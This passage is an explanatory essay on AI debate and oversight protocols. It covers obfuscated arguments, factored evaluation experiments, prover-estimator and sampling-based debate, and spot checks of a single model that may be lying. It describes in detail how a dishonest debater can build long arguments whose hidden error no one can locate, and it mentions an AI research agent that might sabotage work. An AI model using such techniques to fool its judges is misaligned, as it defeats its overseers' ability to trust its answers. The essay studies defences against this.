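| Claiming slightly too much certainty | Scores based on stated probabilities |

The penalty works because an honest debater who knows where the error is can recover the points by exposing it, while a debater with no error to expose keeps losing points.

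Suppose Alice says that each of 100 claims is 99.99% certain, while her opponent gives the honest figure of 98%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, Alice wins 98 times. The new rule instead uses the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. Alice gains about 0.02 points for each true claim and loses about 5.3 for each false one, so over the 100 claims she gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6.

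In August 2020, Barnes asked for outsiders to attack the team's rules in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wanted people who were very good at "argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes for the final round. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful people who didn't know the subject.

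The team used these tests to find faults in the rules, and kept changing the format as problems appeared. The debates are therefore better evidence about which tricks work than about how often judges would be right under any one set of rules.

### One wrong step, and no idea where

The problem that remained after these changes had already appeared in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could still use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

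Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). Suppose Alice gives a long argument for a false answer. She and her opponent, Bob, both know the answer is false, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where it is. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose the argument has *n* steps and exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks *k* steps at random, the chance of finding the error is *k*/*n*. Halving no longer improves on this, because Bob has to guess which half contains the error and is right half the time. Reaching a single step takes log₂ *n* guesses, so the chance that all of them are right is ½ to the power log₂ *n*, which is 1/*n*. With 1,024 steps, Bob makes ten guesses and reaches the faulty step in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

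Repeating the debate is a poor remedy. It would take 710 debates, with fresh guesses each time, for an even chance of finding the error, and 3,067 for a 95% chance. Reading all 1,024 steps once would be less work. Cross-examination doesn't help, because neither Alice nor a copy of her knows where the error is. The rule about choosing subjects also penalizes Bob for wrong guesses.

The prime-counting game fails in this way once the ranges are too large for the debaters to count. Barnes and colleagues consider a counting problem in which both debaters know the correct total for a huge range and can count small blocks exactly, but have to estimate anything in between. Suppose Alice overstates the total by eight. She estimates the count in each half, then raises both estimates so that they add up to her false total, which puts about four extra in each. Bob's estimates aren't precise enough to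 show which half is worse, so he picks one, and Alice divides it again. After ten rounds the expected excess is 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. If the estimates are fairly good, the debate will probably end at a block for which Alice's count is exactly right.

### Making such an argument on purpose

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Finding the two primes is extremely hard, but a quick test can show that the number isn't prime. Bob says it has smaller factors, and supports this with the test and a proof that the test works. Alice says it has none. She makes two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it, and she chooses X so that both claims look equally doubtful.

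Bob knows at least one claim is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process and factor the number. Alice can keep dividing the range into more intervals, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of them will ever contain a factor. Nearly all her claims are therefore true, and she can make them without knowing the factors.

The same can be done in pure logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can check. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these is false. (In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.) She supports each claim with two more, using further unknown statements B and C:

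| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then (if A, then F)", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels of this give 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

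In an ordinary debate, Alice would look for sub-claims that an honest debater might plausibly make and have about a 50% chance of being true even though her answer is wrong. After enough of these, she is either defending something true or has so many unchallenged false claims that the rest of her argument is easy. Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this kind about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the errors except to look at every statement.

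### "There is a mistake in it somewhere"

If the judge lets Bob win by saying that Alice's argument must contain an error, the judge also has to let Alice win by saying the same about any long argument of Bob's, including a correct one. Every answer that needs a long defense would then lose, so the protocol would gain soundness by giving up completeness. If the judge instead requires Bob to name the faulty step, Alice wins with her 1,024 claims. Calling it a draw isn't much better, because a debate that a dishonest player can always draw is unusable, as Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021).

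Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell a sound argument from one with a single error. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to have one error. If the judge checks a random step and finds it correct, the probability of an error falls from 50% to 49.98%. After the judge has checked 100 different steps and found them all correct, it is still about 47%.

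Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognize obfuscated arguments by how they look, and found that honest arguments look much the same. One possible sign is that the argument doesn't match how the debater reached the answer, but an honest expert explaining physics to a layperson also has to replace intuitions with explicit steps. Another is that the argument is long and would fail if any step did, but this was also true of their honest arguments. Two of these had about 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument written out.

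A judge can partly get around this problem when they can tell that any error ought to be easy to find. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would really defeat a debate. The proof that the quick test works is short enough for Alice to inspect, so her failure to find a mistake counts against her, while Bob's failure to factor the number means very little. In physics, it is harder to show that an error would be easy to find. An expert who has solved many similar problems may feel that Alice's approach is needlessly messy, but a judge who hasn't solved any can't check that feeling.

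This is a large loss for the theory of debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can no longer trust every conclusion in NEXP, only those in the class MA, which have complete proofs of polynomial length that a verifier using random choices can check efficiently. The debaters could then just write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human checker go through every step.

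How often this would happen with real models is much less certain. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that people can write such arguments. The team had written some, looked them over and judged that a debater would get good at it with practice. A reply in the comments to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak versions are common but that Bob could usually win with more computing time than Alice. Factoring is unusual because even a great deal of extra work may reveal nothing.

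### Showing each judge a single step

A check can also fail when somebody knows exactly where the error is. Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organization, found this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment on what they call factored evaluation. They divided an argument among many judges, showed each judge only one step, and combined the verdicts.

The arguments concerned film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with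 the quotations for and against it. At least four judges assessed each step, and if any step failed, the whole claim failed.

Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on arguments with sub-claims. Those arguments averaged 4.2 steps. For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, with or without quotations.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
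|---|---|---|---|
| The claim by itself | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row is less encouraging than its single accepted false claim suggests. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. This makes the results look better than they are, as the first row shows. Judges with no evidence appear never to accept a false claim there, because the chosen settings accepted only two claims.

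The combined verdict also depended heavily on those settings. In the best setting for arguments with sub-claims, a step failed if roughly the most skeptical of its judges gave it less than a 23% chance of being true. Using the median judge and a 75% cutoff instead lowered accuracy to 55%, and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims.

The main reason was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average probability for most steps was above 50% even when the expert knew the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass makes such noise worse. If a sound step passes 80% of the time, independently of the others, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time. Ought accepted about the same share of true claims, though some of the rejected arguments did have weak steps because the experts had made mistakes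 in writing them.

Many of the disagreements came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The quotations supporting the claim called them "kids" and "brats". Someone who had read the whole review would know that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters to correct the impression.

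In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them gave the politics as the reason for the excitement, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation could show that something was missing. Under one of Ought's settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind.

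Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph described the small humiliations in a woman's life. The paragraph as a whole showed that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did, so there was nothing short to quote.

Ought lists other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote the claims and the arguments for them, some people judged more than one step of the same argument, and judges of arguments with sub-claims sometimes saw more text than other judges did. The difference between 65% and 69% is too small to show that dividing the argument further helped.

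### Finding the error and recognizing it

In the high-school activists example, the second expert knew which step was wrong and why. More computing power wouldn't have helped, but a longer quotation or a rebuttal in the expert's own words might have, and Ought recommended allowing both. In the Chinese film example, the OpenAI team's extra question about whether the claims support the answer would have let the expert object. In the RSA-2048 example, the judge could check any sufficiently small range, but nobody can identify the right one, and showing the judge more of the argument wouldn't help.

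A debate over a long argument can end with the wrong verdict even if it reaches the right statement. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

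Plans for using debate now explicitly depend on avoiding errors that nobody can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. In this one, debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, and one of the main assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, whose errors nobody can locate.

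The assumption is needed because a debate that follows one path through the tree of arguments would probably miss an obfuscated argument that examining the whole tree would expose. Buhl and colleagues call this the main way that this part of their case could fail. They relied on a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published soon afterwards in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). That protocol works only if small errors in the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. Li and colleagues have since designed a separate protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees that the earlier one lacks.

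Buhl and colleagues judge that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and they leave open whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice. They also note that the protocol they chose lacks a protection that cross-examination provides. A debater could define a term one way in one sub-claim and another way in the next, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg, and a judge who sees only the final sub-claim might not notice.

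## Arguments that may not depend on a single sub-claim

Honest debaters with limited computing power can lose to a false argument because they cannot find its error. Three protocols are designed to prevent this. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument so that Bob can check every step. Prover-estimator debate and a 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues let her leave most of it unwritten, but they work well only if her conclusion could still hold when some of its sub-claims are wrong.

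### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that doubly-efficient debate, a form of cross-examination, limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win. In the simplest version, the judge needs one human judgment, however large *T* is. A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power still loses, because every step is written out and the opponent can check each one.

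Alice and Bob also have to know how people would judge the steps. If a contract has 50,000 clauses, Alice has to say whether a person would find each one fair. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats these answers as the model's predictions, which take computing time but no human attention. A person makes only the judgment at the end of the debate. After training, even that is unnecessary, because the user can trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate how well the models can predict human judgments.

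The drawback is the length of the argument. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 10,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, but a person could judge each step only if the model broke it into another 10,000. The full argument would have 100 million steps. Alice could instead write her 10,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and expand only that one, for a total of 20,000. But Bob would have to pick the false step before seeing it expanded, and he may not know which one it is.

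*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a remedy in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. If she claims that a huge number has no factors in any of a thousand intervals, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of her about the product. If the copy also says there are no factors, Bob can prove it wrong by revealing his primes. However, the test works only if Bob can plant a solution without Alice noticing, and he can't do that for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions.

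### When people disagree about a step

A single human judgment is enough only if everyone would make the same judgment. Otherwise Alice has to state how likely people are to agree, as in the caffeine review, and she can get this slightly wrong. A judge who checks one step wouldn't notice an error of a hundredth of a percentage point, but a thousand such errors could change the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a Lipschitz condition, which limits the combined effect of small errors. A task is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* × ε.

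For example, suppose a contract passes only if a reader approves all 1,000 of its clauses, and the reader is certain to approve each one. If the chance of approving each clause drops to 99.99%, the chance that the contract passes drops to about 90%. A change of 0.01 percentage points per clause changes the result by almost ten points, and *K* for this task is 1,000. If the contract passed whenever the reader approved one randomly chosen clause, the result would change by only 0.01 points, and *K* would be about 1.

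The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the contract in which every clause counts, *K* is 1,000 and *K*² is a million, so reading all 1,000 clauses would be easier.

"A constant number of human judgments" doesn't necessarily mean a small number. Even when *K* is 1, the printed protocol has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect very small errors in Alice's probability. The constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so this figure is a poor guide to what a practical version would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a slightly different version of the theorem with the proof checker Lean, and they advise readers to trust that version's constants over the printed ones.

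### Betting on Bob's mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, so he doesn't have to name a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. She can also gain points during the debate if Bob's estimates for the sub-claims are inconsistent with his earlier estimate for the claim they support.

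Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that his estimate for one of them is too low, she gains 0.1 points when that sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points when it is false. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she bet that the estimate was too high. She could expect to gain points only if she knew something about where the error was.

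Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using somewhat more computing power than she has. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate, so she does better by being honest than by being dishonest.

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a true argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He again gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his false statement that the main claim fails. Alice knows that all ten are true, but whichever she picks, Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If he does this again at the next level, he is wrong by only 0.01, so he is barely penalized for denying a true claim.

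Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the decomposition to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For a claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be right, ρ is 10, because ten separate risks of 1% can add up to 10%.

If ρ is 4 and Bob insists that a true claim is false, he must be wrong by at least a quarter about one of the sub-claims. Alice picks the one he is most wrong about. At each further level, Bob can cut his error to a quarter, but the stakes quadruple, so he eventually loses more by lying than he gained.

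If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she is right. But instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so the protocol is still sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety.

The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others. This made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

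In the corrected theorem, the bound on Bob's work grows with 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. For ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, and for 99 it is about 10⁸⁹. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers to the sub-claims, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether a faster procedure is possible and suggests that it probably isn't without further assumptions.

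### Sampling from 99 papers

Li and colleagues replaced Bob's estimates with random sampling. In their example, an AI agent has done a quantitative social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everybody agrees in advance that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers both support it and are correct. In each sub-claim, Alice says whether a particular paper meets this standard.

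Suppose Alice concludes that most of 99 papers support the assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without reading any papers, and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking one she misreported.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report among those 50 would be enough to make her majority claim wrong. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that report.

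| Papers Alice says support her | False reports needed if she is wrong | Chance that one sample finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

In this table, ρ is one divided by the chance in the third column. For the case of two thirds, Li and colleagues round the chance to 1/4 and ρ to 4, which are the limits as the number of papers grows.

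Their protocol sets a maximum for ρ in advance. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob calculates ρ from her answers, and Alice loses immediately if ρ exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers, because 65 would give a ρ of 4.06. If ρ is within the maximum, Bob samples a sub-claim, and Alice divides it the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong.

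### Fractional block sensitivity

The majority rule is easy to handle because every supporting paper counts equally. For other rules, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm has to make.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. If she says that 66 papers support her, any 17 of those form a sensitive block. If she says 50, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit into the argument without using any sub-claim more than once, where a block may count as a fraction. Formally, it is the solution of a linear program, which maximizes a sum under linear constraints. Give each sensitive block B a weight *w*(B), and let ρ be the largest possible total of these weights, subject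 to two constraints:

- *w*(B) ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B.
- For every sub-claim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* add up to at most 1.

With 50 supporting papers, each paper can be its own block of weight 1, so ρ is 50. With 66 papers, three separate blocks of 17 give a total weight of 3 but leave 15 papers unused. Spreading small weights evenly over all possible blocks of 17 uses every paper fully and raises the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

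Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 and minimizes the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, each of them gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0.

Bob can use the dual weights to sample, picking each sub-claim *i* with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which ones are false.

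This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. A decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols handle the same arguments.

Bob's calculation is a single division for a majority vote, but it can be harder for other rules. A rule for combining 99 sub-claims might have an enormous number of sensitive blocks, and each one adds a constraint to the dual.

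### Who pays for a thousand debates

Suppose each of the 99 sub-claims rests on 99 others, and so on for five levels, giving 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, sub-claims at the bottom. If Alice's answer is false and ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false sub-claim each time he samples from those beneath a false claim. His chance of ending at a false one is therefore at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. At that minimum chance, it takes about 4,714 debates to catch a false answer with 99% probability.

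Li and colleagues don't report the human judge's share of this work separately. In their protocol, each debate ends by comparing Alice's last answer with the human-judgment oracle. If a person provides each judgment, 4,714 debates require 4,714 human judgments, which is far fewer than 9.5 billion but far more than one.

Bob could do most of this work. In the model, he can also consult the oracle, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. He could run the 4,714 debates with his own predictions and show a person only a debate in which he expects Alice's last answer to be wrong. Li and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they write that Bob can efficiently identify a flawed sub-claim for the human judge.

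| Method | Answers Alice has to give | Bob's work | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking everything | Over 9.5 billion | None | 9.5 billion |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Over 9.5 billion | Finding a false answer among them | 1 |
| Sampling, with a person judging every debate | 2.3 million | Calculating ρ and sampling | 4,714 |
| Sampling, with Bob predicting the judgments | 2.3 million | The same, plus 4,714 predictions | 1 |

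Alice gives 99 answers at each of five levels, or 495 in each debate, for a total of 2.3 million over all the debates. An honest Alice also has to be able to answer every sub-claim that comes up, so the protocol doesn't help her with an argument whose parts she can't assess.

Human mistakes matter much more when there are thousands of judgments. If people wrongly reject 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,714 debates, and one loss is enough to reject her answer. Having several people recheck each rejected sub-claim would prevent most of these losses, as long as their mistakes are independent.

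If Bob decides which debate a person sees, he can look for a true sub-claim that most people get wrong, and asking more people won't help. Irving gives an example of such a shared bias in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), where he says people tend to be too hopeful about new safety schemes. This bias could do harm because many organizations plan to have AI systems do safety research under this kind of supervision.

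### Better guarantees, and a limit

The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds on average over a set of questions, so an Alice who is usually honest could still get away with a lie on a particular one. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee. For any false answer, whatever Alice does, each debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels.

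The new protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays the best response to it. Bob's estimates have to suit the particular Alice he faces, so he may have to learn new ones when Alice changes during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the sampling protocol, Bob can use the same rule against every Alice, which should make training more stable.

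Li and colleagues also show that no other protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that can see the whole tree of sub-claims and ask the human-judgment oracle about *m* of the bottom ones. However the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of bottom sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion, and the checker has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. If it misses them all, it can't tell whether Alice is right. To be right 95% of the time in the example with ρ = 4 and five levels, it has to ask at least 922 questions, compared with the 1,024 debates that give Bob one expected success.

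This bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't rule out a protocol with a single human judgment, but Bob or the judge still has to do the searching. The bound also doesn't contradict the result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge may need to read only about log *n* bits of a debate, because that result assumes all-powerful debaters and doesn't count their work.

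The bound applies only if human judgment is a black box, so that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. But real judgments have patterns. Somebody who rejects one paper for a faulty method will probably reject others that use it, and a protocol might exploit this. In other areas of complexity theory, dropping the black-box assumption has led to much stronger protocols. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would be enough.

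### Can people afford to refuse fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues think it is natural to reject an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments. This seems right in the example of the papers. If each of Alice's 50 reports has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is only 36%. Even if Alice were completely honest, a bare majority would only weakly support her assumption.

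A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, but each step can be practically certain, so a proof of a thousand steps may deserve far more confidence than a survey of 99 papers. When a claim needs all of its *q* sub-claims to be true, ρ equals *q*. If the maximum ρ is 4, Bob can object as soon as Alice lists five steps that must all hold.

But Alice can get around the objection by grouping the steps. She can divide a proof of 1,024 steps into four parts, each of those into four more, and so on for five levels. Every division then has a ρ of 4, so Bob can't object and the protocol doesn't have to refuse the proof. However, if one step is false, each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, so the protocol is no more efficient than checking steps at random.

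In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes concluded that proofs and other arguments in which errors accumulate were "out". It is more accurate to say that the corrected definition allows these arguments but does not reduce what they require.

Claiming that a proof is wrong takes much less work. Alice has to know which step is false, but once she marks it, her conclusion depends only on that step, so ρ is 1 and Bob always picks it.

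Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, where a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. One faulty definition was enough to invalidate their own main theorem, which supports checking the mathematical sub-claims in Lean.

Some fragile arguments can't be written in Lean. A contract is sound only if every clause is, a company has complied with the law only if it has broken none of the laws that apply to it, and a program is free of backdoors only if no part of it contains one. These are typical of the tasks for which people want scalable oversight. The arguments for such claims are structured like proofs but lack a proof's certainty. Doubly-efficient debate could handle the contract, because its clauses are already written down and a capable Bob could check each one. Bob can't do this when the full argument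 is too long to write.

Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument more robust by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change. Even if no single test shows that the code works, a good set of tests together may do so, and the conclusion can still hold if a few of the tests are bad. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. They adapt John von Neumann's method for building reliable computers from unreliable parts, which takes majority votes among several copies.

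However, the pieces of evidence may not be independent. If all 66 papers use the same faulty dataset, a judge who doesn't know about the fault will approve all of them. The rule for combining the evidence can also fail. In Li and colleagues' protocol, everybody accepts beforehand that a majority of papers is enough to justify the assumption. If a majority isn't enough, sampling papers won't reveal the mistake, however large Alice's majority is. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one such weak point. For example, Alice may begin by defining a vague question, and if she gets this wrong, all her later evidence may answer a different question.

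Nobody knows how often a model with a correct answer could produce a stable argument for it. Barnes doubts that prover-estimator debate solves the examples that led her and Christiano to describe obfuscated arguments. She mentions a model that has learned a language without ever seeing translated texts. It may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument for its translation. But she thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

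Jacob Pfau, replying to her, proposed a test in which the debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another particular theorem, while the judge would see neither the book nor the proof. A dishonest debater could present a valid proof that isn't the one in the book, so checking the steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

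## Random checks of a single model's answer

All the protocols so far need an honest and capable Bob to catch a false answer. Chen and colleagues ask how well a judge can catch false answers without Bob by questioning a single model that may be lying.

For ordinary calculations, cryptographers have built proof systems that let a computer check the result of a long calculation done by a much more powerful, untrusted one. Blockchains already use these systems. But they need a precise mathematical description of every step, and a person's opinion of a contract clause doesn't have one. The judge therefore needs a method that still works when some steps are queries to a black box, whatever the box contains. Complexity theorists say that such a method "relativizes".

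### When one answer can change everything

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no method of this kind can save the judge much work on every task. Their hard case is a parity, such as whether the number of yeses among 1,000 yes-or-no human judgments is odd. Changing any one judgment reverses the result.

Suppose a judge has a procedure that always accepts an honest Alice and asks people only 100 of the 1,000 questions. A dishonest Alice can pick one question at random, pretend that people would answer it the other way, and otherwise do exactly what an honest Alice would do. Her result is then wrong, but the judge sees the same conversation that an honest Alice would have produced if people really did answer that way, and can notice the difference only by asking that question. With 100 questions, the judge misses it at least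 90% of the time and accepts the wrong result. To reduce that chance to 5%, the judge has to ask 950 questions.

Barbara and colleagues show that the judge can't avoid this problem by questioning Alice over many rounds, or by assuming her computing power is limited. Bob would solve it, because he could name the question she lied about.

The ROM in the title is the random oracle model, in which each answer is like an independent coin toss, so knowing 999 of them reveals nothing about the last. Human judgments have more of a pattern. The theorem therefore shows only that a checking method must exploit some property of the task or the judgments, not that any particular real task is impossible to check.

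Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose having the oracle sign its answers. A laboratory, for example, could attach a digital signature to each test result. Alice couldn't forge the signatures, so the judge could rely on the signed results she presents without repeating any tests. This works for every task, including the parity, but the oracle still has to produce every answer that Alice uses. A human oracle would have to make and sign all 1,000 judgments, which saves no human time, so signatures seem better suited to databases and laboratory instruments.

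### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues instead restrict the task to computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose that 66 of the 99 papers in the earlier survey support the statistical assumption. Changing 16 answers would still leave a majority in favor, so ε is 16/99, or about 0.16. If Alice wants to report that most papers don't support the assumption, she has to lie about at least 17 of them.

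In general, a false output requires more than a fraction ε of false answers. If the judge checks *k* answers at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε. (The fractional block sensitivity of such a computation is also at most 1/ε.)

| ε | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
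| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many judgments Alice's result is based on. If ε is 1%, 299 checks are enough for ten thousand judgments or ten billion.

However, robustness is a property of the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. If only 50 of the 99 papers actually supported the assumption, Alice could deny it by lying about one paper, and 29 checks would probably miss that lie. The judge therefore has to be confident beforehand that the true answers aren't close to a tie. Li and colleagues instead measure the margin in Alice's own answers and reject her if it is too small.

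Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse isn't very meaningful. They also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Having several people judge each clause protects against human mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract easier to spot-check. Suppose nine people judge each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, giving 9,000 answers, and one clause is unfair. If all nine recognize the unfair clause, Alice has to misreport only five of their answers about it to get the contract accepted. The judge would have to recheck more than 4,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding one of those five, so reading the 1,000 clauses would be quicker. Asking more people raises the number of answers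 Alice must misreport, but it raises the total number of answers just as fast.

### Answering before the questions are known

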